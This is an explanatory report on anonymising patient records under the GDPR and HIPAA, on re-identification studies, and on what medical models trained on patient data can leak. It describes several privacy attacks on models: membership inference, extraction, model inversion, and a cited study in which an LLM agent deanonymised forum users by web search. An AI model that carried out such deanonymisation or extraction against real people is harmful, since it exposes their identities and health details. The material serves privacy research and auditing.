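For example, a release might show that patients over 80 with a broken hip usually stay in hospital for more than a week. A reader can apply this to an 85-year-old neighbour with a broken hip, but would reach the same conclusion if the hospital had left the neighbour's record out. If the release also gives the average cost of treating a certain blood disorder, and only one patient has it, the "average" is the cost of her treatment, and the hospital could not calculate it without her record.

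Several harmless totals can have the same effect when combined. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the total it pays its engineers, €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that the company has six engineers and pays five of them, who make up one team, €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. The board notes that similar attacks can extract data from AI models.

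#### When a criterion fails

Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the hospital has to examine whether the failure lets someone identify a patient. A record may be unique without helping anyone to work out whose it is. If someone can link it to a second dataset, the hospital has to check whether the combined information identifies the person. A name in the second dataset will identify them, but sex, year of birth and a shortened postcode usually won't. If the link does not identify anyone directly, the hospital has to test the combined information against the criteria again.

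The draft applies this to a research institute that has deleted the original personal data but kept a table of diagnoses. Anyone who knows a patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode, and also knows that the patient is in the table, could link the patient to a diagnosis. The institute restricts access and prevents copying, but it assumes that hackers or an accident might still expose the table. Friends and relatives may know the necessary facts, but they are extremely unlikely to receive leaked data. The staff never dealt with the patients, and nobody kept a list of who was included. The institute therefore concludes that nobody likely to see the table would know that a given person was in it.

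This reasoning holds only if every patient is hard to pick out. If the anonymisation works for 199,999 people and fails for one, the EDPB would treat the whole dataset as containing personal data unless the holder handles the parts separately. Anonymising the records itself processes health data, so the hospital also needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception to do it.

### Too strict or too lax?

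The commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* accepts the EDPB's legal reasoning but considers the draft too burdensome. It argues that the draft gives hospitals and start-ups the right questions but no practical way to answer them, such as a recognised set of tests or an independent audit. The long list of possible attackers may lead cautious lawyers to assume the worst case. It also argues that the draft gives too little weight to contracts, logging, audits and researcher accreditation, which in practice make controlled research environments safer than a public download.

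Privacy campaigners worry that a relative test could let a company strip personal data of protection by passing them to a recipient that cannot identify anyone. *Anonymisation After SRB* argues that the rule for processors blocks the most obvious way of doing this. Its companion piece, *Context Is Not a Loophole*, calls much of the campaigners' response "politically understandable, but legally poor", and argues that if anonymisation becomes too unattractive, organisations will keep using personal data.

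The rule for processors answers only part of the objection. An independent institute can decide for itself that the summaries are anonymous, and a patient will have little chance to challenge that decision because she may never learn that the institute holds her summary. A strict standard of proof matters more when the organisation carrying out the test benefits from the result. The EDPB seems to share this concern. According to Stephenson Harwood, the board opposed a Digital Omnibus proposal to write parts of the *SRB* judgment into the GDPR's definition of personal data.

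The board's treatment of contracts has also drawn criticism. In September 2026 it posted a letter, dated 5 May, about click data from Google's search engine. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the board accepted anonymisation backed by contracts, although it called the data highly unique. A hospital that relies on a strict contract with a research institute could reasonably ask why the draft treats it less generously.

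### HIPAA's two routes

HIPAA's de-identification rule, 45 CFR 164.514, gives a hospital two ways to turn protected health information into data that the Privacy Rule doesn't cover. The hospital can then share the data without a contract or any other restriction on access, according to *Assessing and Minimizing Re-identification Risk in Research Data*.

#### Safe Harbor

Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier. They include the identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members as well as her own:

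- names;
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a zip code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people;
- dates more precise than a year, such as those of birth, admission and death, and ages over 89;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers;
- vehicle and device identifiers;
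- web addresses and IP addresses;
- fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, and full-face photographs;
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

Diagnoses, treatments and test results are not on the list of identifiers to remove. The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient. Under HHS guidance from 2012, this means clear and direct knowledge. A hospital does not have it merely because its staff have read studies about re-identification. In one of the guidance's examples, a hospital has actual knowledge because a record shows that a patient gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once, and the hospital knows that the news media covered the birth.

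The list is easy to apply to a database with separate columns for names and dates of birth, but in a discharge summary, software has to find the identifiers in the prose. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a comparison on a set of nursing notes in which a neural model trained on other notes found 39% of the names and tools that use dictionaries found 97%. If the 200,000 summaries contain five names each, a tool that finds 97% of the names misses 30,000.

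In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier (2026) reports tests of fifteen detectors on clinical text and concludes that combining enough of them makes pseudonymisation "very safe". A hospital would still need to check this on its own notes, because the neural model in the nursing-note comparison failed on text from another source.

#### Expert Determination

Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical and scientific knowledge must conclude that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the methods and results. The expert considers whether an anticipated recipient could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. This is closer to the EDPB's contextual approach than Safe Harbor is, although the EDPB also wants controllers to consider people who might get the data by accident or theft.

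HIPAA gives no number for "very small". According to *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*, HHS considered setting a maximum probability, such as 0.01, when it wrote the rule. It decided that this was premature, and there was still no threshold twenty years later.

Statisticians have conventions for how much re-identification risk to accept. *De-identifying a public use microdata file*, a Canadian study, finds considerable precedent for a limit of 0.2, especially when the recipient is a trusted researcher or signs an agreement. At that limit, every patient shares the identifying details with at least four others, so a guess at a patient's identity is right at most one time in five. Some data holders have accepted 0.33 under tighter restrictions. Two competent experts could therefore disagree about whether the risk from the same summaries is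 acceptable.

#### The limited data set

A hospital can also create a limited data set for research, public health or health care operations. This data set leaves out 16 kinds of direct identifier but may keep full dates and places such as the town, county and zip code. The data set is still PHI, and the recipient must sign a data use agreement that restricts what it may do with the data. Such agreements often prohibit attempts to identify or contact the patients, according to *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule* (Benitez and Malin, 2010).

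A developer may prefer this version because dates matter in medicine. Under Safe Harbor, a model could learn that a patient had surgery and a blood clot in the same year, but not that the clot came nine days after the surgery.

### How often does re-identification work?

The most famous case of re-identification happened in the 1990s, before the Privacy Rule. The researcher Latanya Sweeney matched hospital records without names to a voter list on date of birth, sex and zip code, and identified the record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. Researchers later estimated that 63% to 87% of Americans have a unique combination of these three details.

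Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, argues that people have read too much into the case. The voter list omitted some residents, so it could not by itself rule out another match in the city. In any event, Safe Harbor now leaves only the year of birth and, at most, the first three digits of the zip code.

Benitez and Malin measured how much difference this makes. They used the 2000 census and assumed an attacker who knows the name, sex, race, age and county of everyone in a state. Suppose a county has 200 men of the same race aged 24. An attacker who knows only the year of birth can't tell them apart. If the attacker knows the full date, the expected number of men who share their birthday with none of the others is

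200 × (364/365)¹⁹⁹ ≈ 116

Researchers estimated that 0.01% to 0.25% of a state's population would be unique in Safe Harbor data, and 10% to 60% in a limited data set, depending on the state. If the hospital's 200,000 patients resembled the population, 20 to 500 of them would be unique under Safe Harbor and 20,000 to 120,000 in the limited data set. These estimates assume an all-knowing attacker. The risk was lower for an attacker who had only the state's voter list, and in some states it was zero. The cost per re-identified person ranged from nothing to $17,000.

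These figures explain why many American lawyers regard Safe Harbor as safe enough. According to *De-identifying a public use microdata file*, an actual attack on Safe Harbor records correctly re-identified only 0.01% of them with certainty. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* also points out that a successful attack on badly prepared data is little evidence of how well a proper standard works.

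But Benitez and Malin counted only demographic details, and other fields can raise the risk considerably. *Evaluation of the Privacy Risks of Personal Health Identifiers and Quasi-Identifiers* compared the variables in a research network's data and found that the share of unique records varied widely. For the end dates of medical conditions, 0.003% of records were unique in the Safe Harbor version and 4.5% in the limited data set. For dates of death, which only 1,155 records had, the shares were 87% and 99%.

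*Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* used facts about the homes of participants in an environmental health study to try to identify them. Even after replacing each year of birth with a range of 10 or 20 years, the researchers correctly named one of 32 participants in one community and narrowed the candidates for four participants to fewer than five each. They got no correct results in two other communities. The sample is small, but it shows that removing demographic details doesn't protect a person much if something else about them is distinctive.

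#### What language models change

Until recently, an attacker who wanted to use the prose in a record had to read it themselves. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could do this work. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, summarised their posts and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web to identify each person. It identified 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

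The researchers also tested the agent on 33 interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. They judged that the agent had identified nine of the scientists, though they could not fully verify the matches.

For larger collections, Lermen and colleagues built a system that works in stages. One model extracts identifying details from the text, a search finds similar profiles, and another model compares the best candidates and scores its confidence in the match. The system found 45.1% of the true matches between Hacker News accounts and LinkedIn profiles, with 99% of its guesses correct. An older method found 0.1%.

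None of this involved medical records. People who link their forum account to their real name are probably easier to find than most, as the researchers acknowledge, and patients seldom publish their medical history. Still, the results weaken the argument that nobody would spend hours trying to identify a patient from a few odd details. Under the GDPR, cost and time are part of the legal test, and the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce both. Safe Harbor's list stays the same however easy the search becomes, and only the actual-knowledge condition could take that into account.

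### One summary under both tests

Suppose the hospital wants to publish the summaries and starts with Safe Harbor. The summary of the woman with the rare blood disorder contains these details.

| Detail | After Safe Harbor | Why it matters to the EDPB's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Name, telephone number, record number | Gone | Identifies her directly |
| Born 14 March 1979 | 1979 | Narrows the search |
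| Home address | First three digits of the zip code | Narrows the search |
| Admitted 3 February 2025 | 2025 | Can match a post or news story from that year |
| Rare blood disorder | Unchanged | Makes her record unique |
| Bleeding after a tooth extraction; two drugs failed | Unchanged | Can match her own account of her illness |
| Brother with the same disorder | His name is gone, the fact remains | Offers a second way to find her |

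The summary can pass Safe Harbor. A diagnosis that other people share doesn't obviously count as a "unique identifying characteristic", the last item on the list, though a lawyer might argue that this disorder does. If the local newspaper had written about her treatment and the hospital knew this, the hospital might well have actual knowledge that the summary could identify her. Without such a fact, the hospital can treat the summary as de-identified.

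The EDPB's criteria give a different result. If no other summary in the set mentions the disorder, her record is unique and fails No Record Isolation. She is also easy to pick out in the wider population. If one person in 500,000 has the disorder and 400,000 people live in her zip code area, the expected number of other people there with it is 0.8. If their birth years are spread evenly over 80 years, the expected number born in 1979, as she was, is 0.01, so she is almost certainly the only one.

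The summary may also fail No Linkage. She might have described the tooth extraction and the failed drugs in an online patient group, or her brother might have raised money for research under his own name. An AI agent could easily search for both. Anyone who links either one to the summary learns the rest of what it says about her, including facts she never published, such as a prescription for an antidepressant. They could not have learned those facts from general knowledge or from a version of the data without her record, so the summary fails No Inference too.

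The contextual approach would hardly help, because the hospital plans to publish the summaries, and the patient's relatives, colleagues and insurer would all have access to them. Her summary is personal data, so the hospital cannot treat the published set as anonymous.

It would have a better case if it sent the summaries only to a secure research institute. But the EDPB's example of such an institute depended on nobody knowing who was in the table. Here, a haematologist who reads the diagnosis and the region may guess at once who the patient is. Keeping the patient's family away from the data does not solve the problem either. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) makes this point about genomic data, where relatives' genetic information can help to identify someone even when the relatives never receive the dataset.

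The hospital could leave her summary out, or replace the diagnosis with "blood disorder" and delete the tooth extraction and the drug names. Her record would then look like those of many other patients. An expert under HIPAA's second route might recommend the same. But nobody could then learn from the data how to treat her disorder, which was perhaps the most valuable information in her summary.

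### The IQVIA decision

In September 2026 the Italian data protection authority applied the European test to a large medical database. IQVIA Solutions Italy, part of a multinational health data company, held information on about one million patients of 800 general practitioners and used it for studies, some of them for drug companies. IQVIA said the data were anonymous, but the authority disagreed and fined it €7 million, according to the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*.

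The problem was mainly that each patient's detailed history was linked to a persistent identifier, so anyone with the database could follow the same person over the years. The records contained the year of birth, sex, diagnoses, symptoms, prescriptions, examinations, vaccinations and location data. Each visit to the doctor adds detail to a record, which eventually makes the history unique to one patient. The authority found that someone could use this data to single out patients, and potentially re-identify them, by reasonably available means.

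HIPAA is more permissive than the GDPR about codes that link a record back to a patient. A hospital may add one to each de-identified record so that the hospital itself can trace the patient later, as long as it doesn't derive the code from information about her or reveal how to reverse it. The record may also keep her year of birth, diagnoses and prescriptions. An American company could therefore keep much of a patient's history in de-identified form if it reduced dates to years and locations to states or large zip code areas.

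IQVIA's database also fell short of a much lower standard, because it contained directly identifying information on about 3,370 patients, with health data for about 3,080 of them. Because the data were personal, IQVIA needed a legal basis, proper notices to patients, limits on how long it kept the data and a risk assessment. The authority found failings on all four.

The EDPB reports that IQVIA has 120 days to comply if it wants to continue. It can accept that it holds personal data, find a legal basis, inform the patients and appoint the general practitioners as its processors. Alternatively, the practitioners can anonymise the records before IQVIA receives them, working independently of the company and with safeguards the authority has specified.

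## What trained models reveal about their patients

The hospital can keep its 200,000 discharge summaries private and still sell the model it trained on them. Anyone with access to the model can then prompt it as often as they like. Researchers have tested what models trained on notes, scans and coded records can reveal about patients. Some reproduced patients' data in bulk, while others revealed almost nothing about any particular person.

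### General patterns and individual records

A model trained on discharge summaries should learn that patients on warfarin need regular blood tests. Generalisation means applying patterns that hold across many patients, such as this one, to new patients. The model may also memorise details from a single record, such as the date of one woman's tooth extraction. In principle, the hospital could distinguish memorisation from generalisation with the comparison the EDPB proposes for anonymised records: train the model again without her summary and see whether it still produces the same text about her.

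Membership inference and extraction are two ways to exploit memorisation. In membership inference, someone who already has all or part of a patient's record works out whether it was in the training data. In extraction, someone gets the contents of a record from the model, including details they may not have had. A model can memorise a record that nobody ever extracts.

It can be hard to tell from a model's output alone whether it has memorised patient data. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with tuberculosis. A model should suggest tuberculosis if the prompt includes weight loss and a cough. If the prompt includes only high blood pressure and knee pain, the same suggestion could mean that the model has memorised this patient's diagnosis.

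### The warfarin study

Fredrikson and colleagues described an attack called model inversion in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014). They studied models that recommend a dose of warfarin from a patient's age, weight, other medicines and genes. According to *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*, variants of one gene, VKORC1, explain about 27% of the variation in the dose patients need.

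The attack runs the model backwards. Suppose someone knows a patient's background and her warfarin dose, but not her genes. They calculate the dose the model would recommend for each possible genotype and see which comes closest to the real one, giving more weight to common genotypes:

P(genotype | dose, background) ∝ P(genotype) × P(dose | genotype, background)

For example, suppose that 40% of people have a variant that lowers the dose they need, and that people with the variant are four times as likely as people without it to need this patient's dose. Knowing her dose then raises the probability that she has the variant from 40% to (0.4 × 4) / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1), or about 73%.

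This calculation works almost as well for a patient who was never in the training data. The data came from an international consortium that had pooled the records of more than 5,700 patients, and one patient hardly changes a simple dosing formula fitted to so many. The attack therefore relied mostly on a real correlation between genes and dose, which is also what makes the model useful to doctors. A patient may reasonably object that others can now infer something about her genes from her dose, but she would be almost as exposed if she had refused to take part.

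### When membership is a diagnosis

Shokri and colleagues introduced membership inference in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) to measure what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else. Their attack uses the fact that models are often slightly more confident about records they were trained on. To learn what this difference looks like, they trained their own models, for which they knew which records were included. They also pointed out that if a model concerns a particular disease, learning that a patient's record was used to train it can reveal that she has the disease.

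Suppose a clinic trains a model only on patients with HIV, and an employer wants to know whether a job applicant is one of them. Before running any test, the employer puts the chance at 0.1%. The test flags 10% of the people in the training data and 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million such applicants, 1,000 would be in the training data and the test would flag 100 of them. It would also flag 999 of the other 999,000. The probability that a flagged applicant is in the training data is therefore

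100 / (100 + 999) ≈ 9.1%

If a membership test flags a job applicant, it is about 90 times as likely that she is in the training data, and everyone in that data has HIV. Ten out of eleven flagged applicants would not be in the data, but an employer might reject them anyway.

The result depends heavily on what the employer already knows. If the employer has seen her prescription for a drug used either to treat or to prevent HIV, the starting probability might be 10%, and a flag would raise it to 92%. The result also depends on how often the test wrongly flags outsiders. If that rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, the 9.1% would fall to about 1%. Researchers therefore usually report how many members an attack finds at a low false positive rate. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) links this measure to the GDPR's question of which means of identification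 are reasonably likely to be used.

*Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) argues that researchers should report how often an attack's positive answers are correct when members of the dataset are as rare as they would be in practice. It judges the risk in a set of hospital data to be "extremely low" and says the attacker could learn only whether someone had visited a hospital. That objection is fair for a general hospital. An attacker who works out that a woman with a rare blood disorder is among the 200,000 patients learns that she was admitted, but not why.

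The objection is much weaker for models built around one disease. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so finding out that a person's record was included also reveals that they have the disease.

### Models trained on clinical notes

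In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in missing words, on de-identified hospital notes to which they had added invented names. They then tried to recover from the model which conditions went with which names. Basic probes failed, but the researchers warned that more advanced attacks might succeed.

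*Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) reports a stronger attack for identifying which clinical notes a BERT model was trained on. A simple attack guesses that a note was in the training data if the model predicts its words well, but almost any medical model predicts a routine note well. The stronger attack therefore compares the model's predictions with those of a second model trained on medical literature. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that an attack scores a random member of the training data above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The comparison raised AUROC from 0.662 to 0.900 for single notes, and from 0.915 to 0.992 when the researchers combined all of a patient's notes.

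*Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (2021) also found more leakage when an attacker combined a patient's records, so people who are often in hospital may be easier to detect. These results are consistent with those of Lehman and colleagues, who looked for the link between names and conditions, because a model may reveal that a note was in its training data without revealing what the note says.

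Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested much larger models in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*. *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026. They fine-tuned models with 8 billion weights to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. After this training, one model's first suggestion was correct for 54.8% of new patients, up from 48.6%.

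The researchers then gave this model the opening of each training record and let it continue. They counted a continuation as a match if it contained 30 consecutive tokens from the rest of the record. They ran the same test on the model as it was before fine-tuning.

| Length of the opening | Matches before fine-tuning | Matches after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 100 tokens | 0.08% | 3.89% |
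| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 300 tokens | 4.17% | 23.82% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The middle column matters because clinical notes contain many stock phrases that a model can reproduce without having seen the record. At 500 tokens, fine-tuning accounts for about 21 of the 28 percentage points. But the tester needs a long piece of the record to get this result.

The fine-tuned model's outputs also contained 3,192 identifiers that appeared in the original records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. This total doesn't measure how many patients were exposed, because one record can contain several identifiers, and the name the researchers give as an example belongs to a doctor who signed a report. The researchers also give no count for the model before fine-tuning, so some of the ages may match the records by chance.

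Li and colleagues deliberately left the identifiers in the records, so a hospital that removed them before training would presumably find fewer in the outputs. But the researchers read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records and found 98 sensitive details that the usual definitions of identifiers do not cover, including histories of alcohol and drug use, family relationships, test results and medicines. They also found 30 items that their detection software had missed, though 23 of these were the patient's sex, which Safe Harbor allows a hospital to keep.

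Stopping training earlier would not have avoided the problem. In the second fine-tuned model, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. By the seventh pass, 7.5% of outputs contained a match, and by the tenth, 11.6% did.

Further training on a new task may not remove what a model has memorised. Li and colleagues tested this with a model trained on clinical guidelines. With the longest prompts, the versions before and after fine-tuning shared 87% of the passages that either had memorised. If the same is true of patient records, a hospital that buys a model trained on another hospital's records can't assume that fine-tuning it on its own notes will remove the records it has memorised.

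### Image generators

*Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (Dar, Seyfarth et al., 2024) examined models that generate medical images from random noise. Hospitals hope to publish such images in place of real scans. The study, which appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026, covered 904 knee scans, 242 sets of images of the heart's arteries, 1,000 brain scans and 10,000 X-rays.

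The researchers generated as many images as there were in each training set. Comparing pixels would miss rotated or flipped copies, so they used software that reduces each image to a short list of numbers and compares the lists. They called a generated image a copy if it was more similar to a training image than 95% of the closest matches between training images and real images kept out of training.

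On average, the models had copied 37.2% of the training images, and 68.7% of the generated images were copies. The second figure is higher because a model can copy the same patient's scan many times. Producing these images required no prior knowledge of any patient.

The copies were rarely exact. Two experts each graded 50 of the X-ray copies. One considered 6 of them exact apart from changes such as rotation or brightness, and the other considered 13 exact. Both rejected 6 as not copies, and the rest had small differences such as a missing blood vessel. The software flagged 32.6% of the training images, but it also wrongly flagged 5.9% of X-rays that were not in the training set.

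Someone who has another scan of the same patient could identify whose X-ray it is even without a name, though a stranger may not be able to. The X-ray may also show a disease that the patient has kept private.

### Models trained on coded records

Tests on models of coded events have mostly found weaker leaks. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues studied EHRMamba2, whose training data other researchers can access. Like Comet, it predicts a patient's next medical event. They took the first codes of a patient's record, removed any that referred directly to a sensitive condition, and had the model generate hundreds of possible continuations from the rest. They flagged a patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

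When the prompt contained only the patient's age, the test flagged nobody. When it contained 50 codes, the test flagged 202 patients for mental health conditions, and 72% of these flags were correct. Most of these results could reflect ordinary medical prediction rather than memorisation. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, as a doctor might. Memorisation seemed more likely in another case, where the prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had been discharged soon after arriving, and 31% of the continuations included alcohol abuse. But alcohol can cause falls, so this doesn't prove that the model had memorised the patient's diagnosis.

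To test whether a sensitive prediction came from memorisation or a general pattern, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the patient's age and left the rest of the prompt alone. If a small change in age removes the prediction, they suspect memorisation. In two examples, the model made similar predictions for people of similar ages, which suggests that it had learned a general pattern. The test is imperfect because age affects the risk of many diseases. Membership inference on the same model found no statistically significant difference between patients in the training data and others, even when the prompt contained 1,024 tokens of a patient's record.

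*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi et al., 2026) describes a cleaner way to measure memorisation. The team trained one model on the coded records of 228,508 patients and a second on the same records with a random label, A or B, added to the end of each. Medical knowledge doesn't help predict a random label, so if the second model favours the right one, it must have retained something about that patient.

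The model's AUROC for these labels rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 at its best checkpoint. At that checkpoint, given one patient labelled A and another labelled B, it would rank them correctly about 55% of the time. For patients outside the training data, the AUROC stayed close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The researchers also overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, and it recovered their labels almost perfectly, which shows that the test can detect strong memorisation.

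They also tested real diagnoses. They chose 600 patients with depression, 300 from the training set and 300 others, and gave the original model just enough codes to distinguish each patient's record from every other in the training set. The model then generated 20 continuations per patient. At the best checkpoint, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others. In a third test, the model reproduced 100-token stretches of patients' records only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better for training patients.

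These findings are reassuring about the average patient, but Stibbe and colleagues are careful not to claim more. Their prompts on depression contained little medical information, and the diagnosis can appear so late in a record that the model would have stopped generating before reaching it.

### Patients hidden by the average

Suppose that a membership inference attack works perfectly on 200 of the hospital's 200,000 patients, with an AUROC of 1, and does no better than chance on the rest, with an AUROC of 0.5. The average AUROC across patients would be 0.5005. An auditor who looked only at the average would probably conclude that the model was safe.

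Knolle and colleagues therefore measured the risk for each patient separately. They used seven datasets of X-rays, mammograms, skin and eye images, heart tracings and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so that every patient was in roughly 100 models and absent from the rest. They then compared the models' confidence about a record in the two groups:

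AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence scores when the record was in the training data, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same when it was not, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the result is about 0.92. A patient's score is the highest score among her records, because one successful guess is enough to reveal that she was in the training data.

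In every dataset, the attack was highly successful for a few patients, although its average success was close to guessing. Larger models exposed more people. On a set of skin images, no patient scored 0.95 or more with the smallest model the researchers compared. The share rose to 1 in 10,000 with a larger model and 1 in 10 with the largest model for which they report this figure. The attacker normally needs the patient's record to run the test, but in the emergency department data, some patients remained highly exposed to someone who knew only basic facts such as their age, sex, symptoms and vital signs.

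Unusual patients were often among the most exposed. Knolle and colleagues looked at the 1% of records with the highest scores. In the mammography data, images with findings that suggested cancer were almost 13 times as common in this group as in the whole dataset, even though the models learned only to estimate breast density. In the emergency department data, patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for low-income people, were more than twice as common among the most exposed records. Across the datasets, small groups tended to be overrepresented, but the correlation with group size was weak to moderate.

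A patient's exposure depends on more than rarity. *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, an audit of fine-tuned medical image models, found that the rarest class of images was not the most memorised, and that looking different from the others also mattered. For text, the review *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* reports that models memorise rare and unique sequences at much higher rates than common ones. The woman with the rare blood disorder has reason to worry, because few patients share her diagnosis and her summary is unusual. However, none of these experiments measured how often a text model reproduces the summary of someone with a rare disease.

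### Why the results differ

Model size relative to training data probably explains much of the difference between Li and colleagues' results and Stibbe and colleagues'. Li and colleagues' Yale experiment used 8 billion weights and 10,000 records, or 800,000 weights per record. Stibbe and colleagues' model had 49.5 million weights for 228,508 patients, or about 217 per patient. The comparison is rough, because the larger models' weights also had to store general language. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) likewise warns that small hospital datasets often lead to heavy memorisation.

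Repetition also affects how much a model memorises. When Dar and colleagues increased the number of X-rays from 5,000 to 20,000 but showed the model each one as often as before, the number it memorised rose from about 2,700 to 3,500, although the share fell. When they instead kept the total amount of training fixed, so that the model saw each X-ray less often, it memorised only 5.7% of the 20,000. Hospital records could contain accidental repetition if staff copy paragraphs from one summary to the next.

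The form of the data also affects what can leak. Stibbe and colleagues' software replaced exact test results with ten bands and exact dates with intervals, which removed many details that could distinguish patients. By contrast, a discharge summary keeps the exact figures and the clinician's wording, and an image keeps the shape of the patient's bones.

Finally, the result depends on how much of the record the tester already has. In the Yale experiment, increasing the opening from 50 tokens to 500 raised the share of matches twelvefold. A former spouse or another hospital might have that much of a record, but a stranger usually wouldn't. A high match rate with a long prompt therefore doesn't mean that anyone on the internet could get the same result.

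A null result means only that a particular test found no leak. Lehman and colleagues' basic probes found little, but a different attack on the same kind of model succeeded a year later. A sample can also miss the few patients whose records are exposed. Suppose an auditor tests 300 randomly chosen patients from a hospital's 200,000 and finds no leaks. If 1% of all patients were exposed, the auditor would still get this result about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So the test can't confidently rule out 2,000 exposed patients, and it could easily miss the only woman with a particular disorder.

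### Ranking leaks by what they require and reveal

Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) propose ranking leaks on two scales. The first is how much someone must already know about a patient to cause the leak. At one end a generic prompt is enough, and at the other the person needs information linked to the patient, such as a medication list or a scan. Public information can also count, since a social media post may be very distinctive. The second scale is what the model reveals, from details that someone could link to a patient using other information, such as a scan without a name, to information that identifies her, such as her name and address.

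Five of the six scenarios that illustrate the scales involve leaks. In the other, a hospital reuses research data to train a commercial model, which raises questions about consent but does not by itself disclose anything.

| Model | What the user starts with | What the model reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A public generator of brain scans | A generic request | A near-copy of one patient's scan, without a name |
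| A public tool that writes clinical notes | A rough age, a hospital, a month and some findings | Text close to a real patient's note, including facts she never published |
| A hospital's tool for discharge notes | The words "Follow up with cardiology" in one patient's chart | A different patient's name and a doctor's name and telephone number |
| A hospital's documentation tool | One patient's test results, medicines and earlier notes | An unusual course of treatment that may belong to someone else |
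| A published model for breast cancer tissue | A tissue image from a known patient | That she was in the breast cancer training data |

The researchers recommend broader testing and tighter access when a model can leak a patient's data to someone who knows nothing about the patient. On that view, a generator that copies scans in response to a generic request needs stronger controls than a model that leaks only to someone who already has part of the patient's chart. They also want auditors to compare suspicious outputs with the training data, because language models sometimes produce text that closely matches a document that was not in their training data.

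The framework has no numerical scores, and it isn't always clear how to classify a leak. The researchers class the note-writing tool's leak as one that needs no patient-specific information. But in their scenario, the patient has posted her hospital and distinctive symptoms online, and the prompt contains similar details. Someone who assembled the prompt from her posts would be using patient-specific information to target her.

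Still, the two scales separate cases that an average leakage rate would combine. Suppose the hospital's model tends to reproduce the blood disorder patient's treatment whenever a prompt mentions the disorder. If only doctors at hospitals that bought the model can use it, the text will mostly appear in the drafts of doctors treating similar patients, and those doctors may take it for general medical advice. If the company publishes the weights, her employer could enter the disorder and the region. The employer would learn little new from the output if she has already described her treatment online, but the output could also mention the antidepressant she has told nobody about.

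## When the GDPR allows training on patient records

The GDPR applies when a hospital trains a model on its discharge summaries, even if the finished model reveals nothing about any patient, because copying the summaries into a training set and training on them both count as processing. Since the summaries are health data, the hospital needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception to Article 9's ban on processing such data. It can often find both for research, but a company developing a product to sell will usually struggle to find an Article 9 exception.

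### Two separate requirements

Article 6 lists six legal bases, of which three are realistic for training. Patients can consent. An organisation can process data for a task in the public interest if EU or national law gives it that task, as it often does for state hospitals and universities. Or it can rely on legitimate interests if it needs the data to pursue a lawful interest that the patients' interests do not outweigh. Private hospitals and companies can use this basis, but a public authority cannot use it for its official tasks.

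None of these is enough on its own for health data, which also needs an exception in Article 9(2). In *ZQ v Medizinischer Dienst* (C-667/21, 2023), a German medical service had assessed whether one of its own employees was fit for work. The CJEU held that an organisation relying on the health care exception must also have a legal basis in Article 6. Four of the ten exceptions might cover the hospital's project.

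| Exception in Article 9(2) | Usual legal basis in Article 6 | Who can use it | Training a product for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Explicit consent | Consent | Anyone the patients have agreed to | Possible, if patients agreed to that purpose |
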